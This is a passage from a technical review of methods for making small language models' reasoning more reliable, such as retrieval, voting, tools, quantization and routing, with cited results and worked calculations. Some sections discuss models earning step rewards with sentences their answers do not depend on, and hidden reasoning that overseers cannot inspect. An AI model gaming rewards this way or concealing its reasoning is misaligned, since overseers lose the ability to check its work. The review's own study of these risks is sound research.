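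The same reward also makes declining the better choice whenever the model has less than a 50% chance of being right. On 100 questions that it would answer correctly 40% of the time, always declining avoids 60 wrong answers but loses 40 right ones. That is only 1.5 wrong answers avoided for each right answer lost, a much worse ratio than VeriFY achieved on TriviaQA. Small models fall below 50% on more questions, so the penalty for a wrong answer should depend on how much an error would harm the user.

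### Do the improved steps matter to the answer?

None of these experiments edited the trained model's steps to see whether its answer changed.

| Method | What improved | Properties left untested |
|---|---|---|
| FSPO | Truthfulness of answers; grounding of steps, apparently by its own checker | Reliance, disclosure |
| FaithRL | Grounding of answers and steps | Validity of steps by a separate check, reliance, disclosure |
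| RSAT | Grounding of steps in cited cells, by its own checker | Validity of steps, reliance, disclosure |
| Limited departures | Validity of steps, slightly | Grounding, reliance, disclosure |
| VeriFY | Fewer wrong answers | All four, for the self-check it writes |

Reliance is the most worrying gap because a step reward encourages a model to write acceptable sentences whether or not it uses them. A model that can answer directly could earn the full FaithRL reward by writing a few safe sentences about the passage and giving an answer that doesn't depend on them. Han and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can weaken the connection between reasoning and answer, and rewarding each step does nothing specific to strengthen it. An edit like Xin's would show whether this happens. In the contract example, a tester could change "Arden supplies the goods" to "Birch supplies the goods" and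 see whether the answer changes to match.

In *SCOTT* (2023), Peifeng Wang and colleagues made an early attempt to train a small student model to rely on its own reasoning. They made the teacher model favour words that are more probable given the correct answer than given a wrong one, so that its reasoning would support the correct answer in particular. They also trained the student to give a wrong answer when the reasoning led to one, so that it could not succeed by ignoring the steps. They reported that the student's answers followed its reasoning more closely, with about the same accuracy.

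This kind of training makes false steps more harmful, since a student that follows its reasoning will also follow its mistakes. It would make most sense combined with a reward for true or supported steps, and a test of the combination would need to measure both whether the steps are true or supported and whether the student follows them.

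## Retrieval, checking and self-correction at the time of use

Many people who run a small model can't retrain it. They can still change what happens when it answers a question, by giving it a text to work from, asking it to check its work, taking several answers or handing part of the job to another program. Any of these remedies can repair wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. If a model alone gets a share *p* of questions right, and the remedy repairs a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, accuracy changes by

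(1 − *p*)*r* − *ps*.

If a model answers 20% of questions correctly and a correction method makes half of those answers wrong, the method must also fix one in eight of the originally wrong answers to keep accuracy at 20%.

### Supplying the right text

Retrieval should suit small models, because the passages it adds to the prompt can supply facts that their parameters lack. Advani tested the best case by giving the models correct context, which rules out search errors. The test used the same models and step scores as the study's count of flawed reasoning chains.

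The context raised the average step score by 0.51 to 0.93 standard deviations on HotpotQA and by 0.23 to 0.43 on GSM8K, but hardly changed it on ARC. The mean effect was 0.41 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a chain written with the context would outscore one written without it about 61% of the time.

Advani acknowledges that a real search would do worse. Even these gains may be inflated. For HotpotQA, the context was the sentences that support the answer. For GSM8K and ARC, it was a "ground-truth decomposition" (the supplement's term), apparently a reference breakdown of the solution. A model could score well by copying that breakdown, especially if the judge checked each step against the context, as described in the supplement.

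Advani also reports that context reduced calculation errors from 60.3% to 52.7% of the flawed steps and raised invented information from 25.2% to 29.7%. Advani doesn't give the total number of flawed steps, so we can't tell whether inventions became more common. If context reduced the total from 100 to 80, for example, the number of inventions would fall from about 25 to 24 even though their share rose. Inventions became more common only if the total fell by less than about 15%.

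### A retriever that makes mistakes

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested small models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using a real search over 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia. Pandey first asked each model the questions without any passages, then measured how retrieval changed its right answers and, separately, its wrong ones. For the second half of the table, Pandey replaced the search results with a passage known to contain the answer. The last row is calculated from the paper's figures.

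| Qwen2.5, 4-bit weights (%) | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without passages | 9.0 | 13.6 | 18.5 |
| Real search: wrong answers repaired | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Real search: right answers spoiled | 64.0 | 53.6 | 51.2 |
| Real search: change in accuracy (points) | −1.6 | −1.9 | −3.0 |
| Chosen passage: wrong answers repaired | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Chosen passage: right answers spoiled | 57.0 | 45.6 | 41.6 |
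| Chosen passage: change in accuracy (points) | +4.0 | +4.9 | +4.2 |

Pandey concludes that the main obstacle is the models' inability to use passages, not the quality of the search. But better passages turned a loss into a gain at all three sizes. The search was also poor. It placed a passage containing the answer among its top five for only about a quarter of the questions. (Pandey's overall figure of 16.3% seems to average in a third set of questions, for which the search found nothing.)

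Even the chosen passages were probably less useful than they sound. Pandey selected them by searching for the answer's exact words, and found a match for 75.6% of the questions in just 2% of Wikipedia. Many of these matches must be accidental, since a passage about an unrelated event in 1889 would count as a match for the answer "1889". About a quarter of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures with a chosen passage were refusals, some of which may have been justified. Small models can do much better with proper evidence. Nie and colleagues found that 92% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers on NewsQA were grounded.

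Pandey's exact-match scoring also made retrieval look worse. A model that answered "Canberra" and added a clause about the year it was selected got no credit. Counting such answers as correct would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's repair rate with chosen passages from 14.6% to about 21%.

Bad passages still seem to do harm. In a smaller trial, Qwen2.5 3B got 19.5% right without passages and 12.0% with them. When told to use the passages only if they helped, it got 12.5%. Compression isn't the whole cause, since retrieval also lowered the score of an uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B from 24.0% to 17.5%.

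Retrieval works better when the collection covers the subject. *How to Discover Knowledge for FutureG* (2026) tested retrieval from specialised documents using multiple-choice questions about a mobile network standard. On the easy questions, Qwen2.5 answered 69% correctly without retrieval and 82% with it. Asking for a chain of thought lowered the score without retrieval to 62% and raised the score with retrieval to 87%. Apparently, the model reasoned well only when it had the relevant facts in front of it.

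Retrieval makes grounding possible, but it guarantees neither grounding nor step validity.

### Answering first, then searching

A search needs a query, and small models are often bad at breaking a complex question into simpler ones. Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, propose letting the model guess first and using the guess to direct the search:

1. The model answers at once, without reasoning.
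2. It writes short statements linking the question to its answer.
3. A search program looks up five passages for each statement.
4. The model reads the question, its guess, the statements and the passages, then gives a final answer.

A model asked which league Luka Modrić plays in might guess La Liga and write that he plays for AC Milan and that AC Milan competes in La Liga. The second statement is false, but it names the right club, so the search can find a passage that places AC Milan in Serie A.

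Sengupta and Wang tested the method on Qwen2.5 7B, using 500 questions from each of three datasets that require combining several facts. On average, its answers matched the reference exactly 20.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% for an ordinary search using the question itself and 14.1% for the first guess alone. Across all 1,500 questions, searching and answering again corrected 163 of 1,289 wrong guesses (13%) but changed 71 of 211 right guesses to wrong ones (34%).

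These results show that the method helps, but they don't show that wrong guesses improve the search. When the researchers hid the guess and the statements from the model in the last step, the score fell to 14.4%, below that of an ordinary search. The description suggests that the hidden statements still directed the search. If so, the passages found with them were less useful on their own than those found with the plain question, and much of the benefit may come from keeping the first guess available when the passages are unhelpful. A direct test would compare the two searches only on questions where the first guess was wrong.

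The method fails when the model can't produce a useful guess. In one case, the model couldn't recall which 1940 film an actor had appeared in, so it wrote statements with placeholders instead of names. The search returned passages about the wrong film, and the model accepted that film as the right one.

Sengupta and Wang also tried skipping the search when the model gave its guess a high enough probability. This avoided searches for about 200 questions in each set and lowered the average score to 18.6%. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) instead recommends that smaller models always search. It found that Qwen3-1.7B relied too much on its own limited knowledge when it could choose whether to search, and did best when trained always to search. Both recommendations agree that a small model shouldn't skip a search merely because it has a guess. A confidence threshold has to be tested on the model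 that will use it.

### Asking the model to check itself

The simplest check is to ask the same model to look for mistakes. Advani tried two instructions, one to review the reasoning after solving the problem and one to verify each step before continuing. The instructions lowered step scores in 78% of the combinations tested, but the harm was small, with mean effects of −0.14 and −0.15 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, a reasoning chain written with either instruction would still outscore one written without it about 46% of the time.

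Advani calls the cause "pseudo-reflection". A model that can't recognise its error can't correct it, but it has still been told to review its answer, so it writes text that resembles a review and may invent a justification for the error. Luo and colleagues' student model similarly repeated a wrong addition and wrote "Correct" after it.

Advani's data don't test this explanation, though it is plausible. Advani infers that the models corrected some calculations and introduced other errors, because calculation errors fell from 60.3% to 56.1% of flawed steps. But if the total number of flawed steps rose by 7.5%, the number of calculation errors didn't fall. The grading may also account for some of the harm, because a judge looking for support in the context could reject a true sentence such as "I have checked my work and found no errors".

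*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) reports a more direct test, in which Llama models had to check calculations with three-digit numbers. As the calculations involved more numbers, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped sharply, while the 3-billion-parameter model's stayed steady. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the drop. The smaller model therefore struggled mainly with the arithmetic, which it would have to redo to check its own solution.

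Small models can correct some of their own reasoning errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in reasoning chains and found that every model tested recovered from some of them. But the planted errors lowered success rates by an average of 78.1% in models under 30 billion parameters, compared with 41.7% in larger ones.

Training can improve self-correction. *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models with fewer than 4 billion parameters on their own attempts and corrections, and reports that they learned to correct answers to factual questions without outside help. This is evidence against a fixed minimum model size for self-correction. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) interprets earlier studies as showing that reinforcement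 learning, not supervised fine-tuning, makes self-correction usable. The 2025 result complicates that view. Fine-tuning may work better when the mistakes in the examples are the model's own.

Reinforcement learning can also be difficult with small models. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) tested an existing method that rewards a model's second attempt while keeping its first attempt close to what it would have written before training. When the method was applied to small models, the reward fell to zero. The paper suggests that the models corrected themselves too rarely at the start for training to reinforce this behavior, and it proposes a modified method.

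Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025) provide weaker counter-evidence in *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*. They rewarded Qwen3-0.6B for stating confidence that matched its results and for avoiding sudden spikes of uncertainty. Its accuracy rose from 34% to 37%, but the test had only 100 mathematics problems, so chance could easily explain the gain. The share of correctly formatted responses also rose, from 52% to 96%. The model never revised an answer, so the experiment tests calibration more than correction.

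### Voting over several chains

Voting, often called self-consistency, samples several chains for the same question and returns the most common answer. It doesn't require the model to recognise a mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual argument that if a model is right on 30% of its attempts and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer can still be the most common. The book adds that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, and cites a gain from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K for a 540-billion-parameter model.

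The argument for voting assumes that wrong answers are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. It compared a vote over five sampled chains with a single chain in which the model always chose its most probable next token. The values in each row are percentages of 200 problems.

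| Model and weights | Problems | Single chain right | Vote right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.5 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemma, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5 | 44.5 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 18.0 | 19.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
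| Gemma, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Voting helped in seven of the eight rows, though several differences are only a few problems and could be due to chance. The one loss could also be due to chance, since voting made 14 right answers wrong and corrected 8 wrong ones. The clearer result is that voting made many right answers wrong for a modest net gain. In 80 to 90% of those cases, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes. Keeping the single chain's answer unless another gets at least three votes might avoid much of this harm, but it would also lose some corrections. Compression made the votes more scattered, raising Qwen's average number of different answers per five samples from 3.8 to 4.2.

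*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on GPQA Diamond, using 64 samples per question. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering one question correctly and a 15% chance on each of two others. With enough votes, it will always get the first right and, if a single wrong answer is the most common response to each of the others, always get those two wrong. Voting then lowers accuracy on two of the three questions but raises average accuracy from 30% to 33%. The high share of damaged questions is therefore less alarming than it sounds, because the model would usually have missed many of them anyway.

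Bahuguna's results show that a large majority among sampled answers does not reliably mean the answer is right. On the questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, where guessing would give 25%. Choosing among chains by the probability of the final letter worked no better. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, Qwen typically made its chosen letter hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next one. The chain had already settled the answer by then, so the probability reflected the chain's conclusion rather than its correctness.

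Voting only chooses an answer and does not ensure any of the four properties of written steps. The voted answers of Jiang and colleagues' medical student model improved while its steps became less reliable.

### Calculators, code and solvers

An outside program can reliably do the operations that small models do unreliably, but the model can still give it the wrong calculation. In Advani's sum, the program would correctly multiply 80 by 0.2 even though the question calls for 0.15. If the program's output is used as the final answer, that answer depends on the code by design, though not necessarily on the prose around it.

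In *T1*, the model samples several solutions and writes a short program to check the calculations in each. The method discards solutions that fail, then uses a second check to score the rest. This way, Llama 3.2 1B outperformed Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. However, the small checkers had learned from a larger model's checks, so the result doesn't show what prompting alone can achieve.

The paper also offers a proof that checking sums without a tool requires memorising an amount of information that grows with the cube of the largest number. That can't be right for every learner, because a short procedure for adding digits and carrying can check any sum without a stored table. The experiment with three-digit numbers is better evidence that tools help.

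Small models often need training before they can use tools. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, found that most of their Qwen2.5 models below 7 billion parameters failed when given only instructions, often writing code that was wrong or that the program couldn't read. After learning from a 32-billion-parameter teacher's use of search and code, the 0.5-billion-parameter model matched a 1.5-billion-parameter one trained on ordinary chains of thought. At each step, the trained models generated eight actions, dropped those that caused errors and chose the most common result. Even a capable model doesn't always benefit from tools. With prompting alone, tools raised the teacher's score on HotpotQA from 36.8% to 56.4% but lowered its score on MATH from 79.2% to 69.2%.

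A symbolic solver takes over the inference as well as the arithmetic. *SAT-RL* (2026) describes a problem for such a solver as consisting of a kind of mathematics, a set of variables, constraints and a question. Suppose someone spends exactly 25 dollars on pens at 2 dollars and notebooks at 3, buying at least one of each. The model writes 2*x* + 3*y* = 25, with *x* and *y* as positive whole numbers. The solver finds four ways to spend the money: 2 pens and 7 notebooks, 5 and 5, 8 and 3, or 11 and 1.

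*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) uses models of up to 14 billion parameters only to translate logic puzzles into facts, rules and a query. The Z3 solver then works out whether the query is true. One version runs the solver twice, the second time with the query negated. If the facts and rules are consistent and determine the answer, exactly one of the two runs should have a solution. If both do, the translation may have left out a rule, and if neither does, the translation contains a contradiction.

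Solver errors also give a model more information than a general request to find mistakes. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains compact models to write input for solvers, lists parser errors, mismatched types, failed assertions and counterexamples as feedback. None of these catches a translation that is consistent but wrong. If a model turns "only members may vote" into "all members may vote", the solver will draw valid conclusions from a rule the user never gave.

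### Separate checkers

When a chain of reasoning is written in ordinary prose, a separate model can estimate whether it is reliable. Advani trained a classifier with about 300,000 parameters to predict which chains the language-model judges would call flawed. Its input is 384 numbers from another small model that summarise the text's meaning, plus seven features such as the number of steps and the length. It takes 5 to 10 milliseconds per chain, about a hundredth of the time a language-model judge needs. On chains held back from training, it caught 87% of the flawed ones, and 88% of the chains it flagged were flawed.

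Those chains came from the same three models and three sets of questions as the training data, so the classifier could do well partly by recognising a model's style or a type of question that often led to flawed chains. A summary of meaning also seems badly suited to distinguishing 0.15 from 0.2, and the classifier learned any mistakes the judges made.

Its warnings would also be less reliable on tasks where fewer chains are flawed. If 60% of the test chains were flawed, then based on the published figures, it wrongly flagged about 18% of the sound ones. With the same error rates on a task where only 20% of chains are flawed, 55% of its warnings would be correct.

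A checker that reads the evidence has a better basis for its decision. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model to judge whether retrieved documents support an answer. Its balanced accuracy was 77.1%, slightly above GPT-4o's 75.9%. The model checks only for this support, and at that accuracy it will still miss many unsupported answers or reject many supported ones. An application could use its warnings to decide when to decline to answer or pass the question to a larger model. Developers should test any such checker on both a model and a task absent from its training before relying on it.

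## Memory, speed and cost against reliability

People usually choose a small model because memory, time or energy is limited, and most ways of making its answers more reliable use more of at least one of these. For example, generating five reasoning chains and taking a vote over their answers uses about five times as many tokens as generating one chain.

### What a chain costs on a small device

A transformer needs a fixed amount of memory for its weights and more for its key-value cache, which stores numbers computed for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, and each stores 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache grows by about 147 kilobytes per token. A reasoning chain of 1,000 tokens adds 0.15 gigabytes, and one of 20,000 adds 3 gigabytes, which is more than the model's weights occupy at 4 bits each.

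Response time depends on the size of the weights and the length of the chain. To write one token, the device has to read nearly all the weights from memory. If a phone can read 50 gigabytes per second, a model with 2 gigabytes of weights can write at most 25 tokens per second. A chain of 1,000 tokens then takes at least 40 seconds, and one of 20,000 takes over 13 minutes. With 8 gigabytes of weights, both would take four times as long. Energy use also grows with both the size of the weights and the length of the chain. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, describe delay, cache size and energy as growing roughly in proportion to chain length.

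### A larger model in fewer bits

A quantized model can take up less memory than a smaller uncompressed one. Xin ran Qwen3-4B on the box-swap problems at 16 and 4 bits, so both versions can be compared with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The memory figures are calculated from the parameter counts.

| Model | Weights (GB) | Right on 24 swaps (%) | Own steps correct up to the edit (%) | Followed the edit (%) |
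|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, 16-bit | 3.4 | 44.7 | 93.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, 4-bit | 2.0 | 67.7 | 88.3 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, 16-bit | 8.0 | 85.0 | 96.2 | 91.3 |

On the longest problems, the compressed 4-billion-parameter model scored 23 points higher than the smaller model, though 17 points lower than it did before compression. Its weights needed about 40% less memory than the smaller model's, or about 25% less if the software keeps the table that converts tokens into numbers at 16 bits, as some programs do.

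However, the smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, got more right than the compressed one in the fourth column, which covers partial chains from problems of every length. Its errors must therefore come mostly in the longest chains, while the compressed model makes more errors early on. For tasks that need only a few steps, the smaller model may be more reliable, though it uses more memory.

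The two models relied on their written steps about equally (85.4% and 86.9%, with overlapping margins of error). Compression lowered the larger model's rate by 4.4 points, but this may only mean that the compressed model made more swap errors after the edit. Xin tested one compression method on one model, so other combinations could give different results.

### Lower precision and longer chains

Compression can also change how much a model writes. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) compressed a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B in several ways and tested it on six sets of reasoning problems. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Two others, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to identify which rounding errors would do the most damage.

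| Weights | Method | Average accuracy (%) | Change in chain length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | – | 72.5 | – |
| 4-bit | Simple rounding | 61.2 | +42.5 |
| 4-bit | GPTQ | 71.6 | +12.0 |
| 4-bit | AWQ | 73.2 | +8.2 |
| 3-bit | GPTQ | 67.1 | +48.7 |
| 3-bit | AWQ | 45.7 | +276.1 |

Each set had at most 100 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little. This model seems to lose almost no accuracy with a good 4-bit method, but it can lose a lot with a poor one or at 3 bits. On three sets of easier questions, even the 3-bit AWQ version lost only 3.3 points, so a general test can miss most of the damage to reasoning.

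Longer reasoning chains can cancel out the time that compression saves. On a server, the 4-bit model generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the 16-bit model, but it took 292 seconds to finish one set of puzzles, compared with 285 for the 16-bit model. On a phone, compression could save more time per token because reading the weights accounts for a larger share of the running time.

Compressing a reasoning model to 3 bits may not make it answer faster, because it can lengthen the model's reasoning. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, compressed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to 3 bits with AWQ. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average reasoning chain grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Reading 3-bit weights takes three-sixteenths as long as reading 16-bit weights, but with 4.5 times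 as many tokens, the total reading time falls by only 16%. The longer cache would probably cancel that saving.

Many of the compressed model's failures came after it had found the right answer. Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the errors, after adjusting its instructions until its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time. The number of chains that showed overthinking, meaning they reached the correct solution but didn't commit to it, rose from 19 to 139. Other errors rose from 53 to 126, so overthinking explains most of the lost accuracy.

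The compressed and original models differed most in their use of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and least in their use of mathematical symbols. Lotfi and colleagues therefore lowered the scores of 50 such words each time the model chose a token. This shortened reasoning chains by 12 to 23% on average, depending on the strength of the penalty, and mostly preserved or improved accuracy. The penalty requires no training, but it discourages useful corrections as well as pointless ones.

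An earlier study, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), found no increase in output length and nearly lossless results with 4-bit weights in distilled models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The studies differ little at 4 bits. Lotfi and colleagues also found chain lengths close to the original, and Lian and colleagues' better methods increased length by only 5 to 12%. The large increases in length appear at 3 bits or with crude rounding.

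Compression seems to hurt very small models most. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), going from 8 to 4 bits lowered Qwen2.5 0.5B's score from 21.3% to 12.8%, while the 32-billion-parameter version lost less than half a point. Lotfi and colleagues saw the same pattern, with the 14-billion-parameter student losing only 4 points on average under 3-bit AWQ. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) argues instead that compression hurts more as models grow, so the pattern may not hold for every kind of model and test.

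The sample text used for compression can strongly affect a model's scores. With 3-bit GPTQ, Lian and colleagues' model averaged 28% when they used Wikipedia text and 65% when they used mathematical reasoning written by the model itself. Two downloads with the same name and bit count could therefore differ greatly in quality. Retraining the model with the rounding in place gave a slightly higher average of 68%.

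Whether compression makes a small model invent more facts is less clear. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes hallucination in quantized models as largely overlooked. *DecompressionLM* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. It had models produce legal concepts and checked them against a collection of texts. The 4-bit GPTQ versions consistently produced the fewest core concepts, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that 4-bit storage holds fewer facts. Separately, 45 to 47% of the concepts from two models with 2.4 and 3 billion parameters failed the check, against an average of 28% for all 21 models, and the failures were mostly rare concepts. Neither result shows how compression changes one model's hallucination rate. To measure that, a tester would have to ask the same model the same questions at 16 and 4 bits and count right, wrong and declined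 answers, because compression could also change how readily the model guesses. Pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them, would need its own test.

### Shorter chains and what they hide

The simplest way to save tokens is to cut the reasoning chain off at a fixed length. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, tried this with Qwen3-4B on four mathematics tests. Lowering the limit from 8,192 to 2,048 tokens reduced the model's average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93% of responses reached the lower limit. Most of the answers counted as correct must therefore have appeared in chains the model never finished.

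Training the model to write less worked much better. Zeng and colleagues scored each token by how probable the model found it compared with the rest of the response:

score = (log probability of the token − average for the response) ÷ standard deviation for the response.

One version of a training method treated the highest-scoring stretches of text as the core of the reasoning and penalised the remaining tokens when a response exceeded its length budget. Qwen3-4B then averaged 1,886 tokens instead of 6,132, with an accuracy of 61.0%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model used about a third as many tokens as before, and its score rose from 40.7% to 42.3%.

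A second version gave extra credit to core tokens in correct attempts. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61.9% to 68.3% but lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter model's to 36.3%. One likely reason is that the smallest model had fewer correct attempts to learn from.

These comparisons favour short chains, because the untrained models also had to stop at 8,192 tokens. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 7,683 tokens and got 30% right, while the reasoning version that Lian and colleagues tested averaged 21,307 tokens and got 76.7% right. The two versions had different training, but the gap suggests that accuracy "preserved" under a tight limit may be far below what a model of this size can reach with more tokens.

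Zeng and colleagues also tried a cheaper approach, deleting the low-scoring parts of a teacher's chains and training a student on the rest. This failed, and their explanation is that deletion can remove information that a later step depends on. For example, a chain might read, "15% is 0.2. Wait, 15 divided by 100 is 0.15. So 80 times 0.15 is 12." Without the middle sentence, the student learns to switch from 0.2 to 0.15 without any justification.

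They describe the failure as consistent with this explanation, not as a test of it. Another of their results supports the explanation. When they labelled 100 low-scoring stretches of text by hand, about a third contained mathematics or a decisive piece of reasoning. The same word can also play different roles. In one chain, an early "Wait" introduced the discovery of a misreading, while a late one reopened a step the model had already confirmed and added about 700 tokens.

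Other methods try to move the steps into the model's weights. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) retrained GPT-2 Small with fewer and fewer written steps until it could multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing any. *Masked Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati, presented at ICML 2026) applies the idea to a 0.5-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student learns to give the solution after seeing 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the teacher's chain of thought.

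The fuller experiments in *Masked Self-Distillation* use Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each serving as its own teacher. The teacher copy receives the question and the first part of a chain. The student copy receives only the question, writes a response, and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each next token. It therefore has to behave as if it had already done the work in the hidden part. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

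| Version | School mathematics (%) | Tokens | Graph colouring (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a chain, before training | 86 | 260 | 29 | 1,500 |
| With a full chain | 94 | 2,300 | 92 | 6,000 |
| Trained with the whole chain hidden | 92 | about 290 | 12 | 70 |
| Trained with 30 to 70% hidden | – | – | 96–97 | 3,300–4,100 |

In graph colouring, the model must assign colours so that no two connected points match. Each choice limits later ones, and the model apparently can't do the whole calculation without writing out steps. But hiding part of the chain of reasoning worked well, and it also worked when an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student.

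Kalwar and colleagues justify hiding the steps partly by citing research that found no causal link between correct steps and correct answers. But their own graph-colouring result shows that the written tokens can be necessary, and Xin's edits show that a false step can determine the answer. The claim may hold for easy problems, but it is too broad to justify removing the steps in general.

These savings make the model's reasoning harder to inspect. When the whole chain is hidden, the model still writes a short solution, but nobody can check how it chose that solution. When only part of the chain is hidden, the remaining text seems disconnected, as if it began in the middle. Readers can't judge whether a missing step is valid or grounded, and testers can't edit it to measure how much the answer depends on it. If a professor's hint influenced the model during the hidden part, the visible part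 is even less likely to mention it.

### Sending some questions to a larger model

A device can also keep a small model for most questions and escalate the doubtful ones to a larger model. Suppose a small model has answered 1,000 questions correctly but 582 of its chains are flawed, which was the average rate in Advani's study. If Advani's small classifier still catches 87% of flawed chains and 88% of its warnings are still correct, the results are:

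| | Escalated | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain | 506 | 76 |
| Sound chain | 69 | 349 |

The larger model receives 575 of the questions, 69 of them needlessly. Of the 425 chains that the device keeps, 76 are flawed, or 18%. If the larger model costs ten times as much per question as the small one, the combined cost per question is 1 + 0.575 × 10 = 6.75 units, compared with 10 for using the larger model every time. Escalation saves money only if the larger model costs at least 2.4 times as much as the small one.

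The larger model's chains can be flawed too. If 30% of its 575 are, the user receives 76 + 173 = 249 flawed chains out of 1,000. That is less than half the original number but far more than the 76 the checker missed. This calculation should use the larger model's rate on the escalated questions, which are probably harder than average. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) measured a similar effect on answer accuracy with two commercial models. The predicted accuracy of the combination, based on the larger model's overall accuracy, was 98.9%, but the actual figure was 98.0%.

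A checker that works for one model may not work for another. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, used GPT-4o-mini to check answers to school mathematics problems. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter version, presumably because a better model's mistakes look more convincing. More errors can still get through from the smaller model because it makes more of them. If the smaller model is wrong on 60% of questions and the larger one on 10%, the checker accepts about 7 wrong answers per 100 questions from the smaller model and 5 or 6 from the larger.

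On harder mathematics, the same checker accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers. GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%, but it sent 46% of all questions to the larger model when 39% of the answers were wrong. By these figures, about 9 in every 100 questions were sent unnecessarily. Whether that is too expensive depends on the price difference, but a strong checker also adds a cost to every question.

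Rajput and colleagues also retrained the 7-billion-parameter model on corrected versions of the answers that the checker had rejected. The true error rate reached 32%, while the checker's estimate stayed near 3%. This result comes from a single training run, but the gap is wide enough to show that an operator needs to check some answers by another method.

Other studies report real savings, mostly where the small model's confidence is informative:

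- *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) escalated low-confidence decisions when scoring students' work. Costs fell by 49 to 81%, and for two of the three model families the loss of agreement was too small to distinguish from chance. The sizes of these commercial "small" models are unknown.
- *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) paired Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Using the larger one as the checker generally paid off on school science questions but brought no cost benefit on medical ones.
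- *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) escalated between two checkers. A 4-bit one with 0.6 billion parameters passed 25% of its cases to one with 8 billion, which saved about half the computation. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 81.5%, close to the 81.8% of the larger checker alone.

The saving must also exceed the cost of the extra errors. If escalating only some questions saves a tenth of a cent per question but causes one more error in every 100, it saves money overall only when an error costs less than 10 cents. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found about the same threshold for combinations of much larger models. Above 10 cents per error, a single large model was generally better, except when compared with a combination whose first model was unusually good at judging its own answers.

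All of these studies measured answers or scores, so they don't show whether escalation improves the written reasoning steps. Escalation also sends the question off the device, so the user loses the privacy and offline use that may have been the reason for choosing a small model.

### Which faults a use can tolerate

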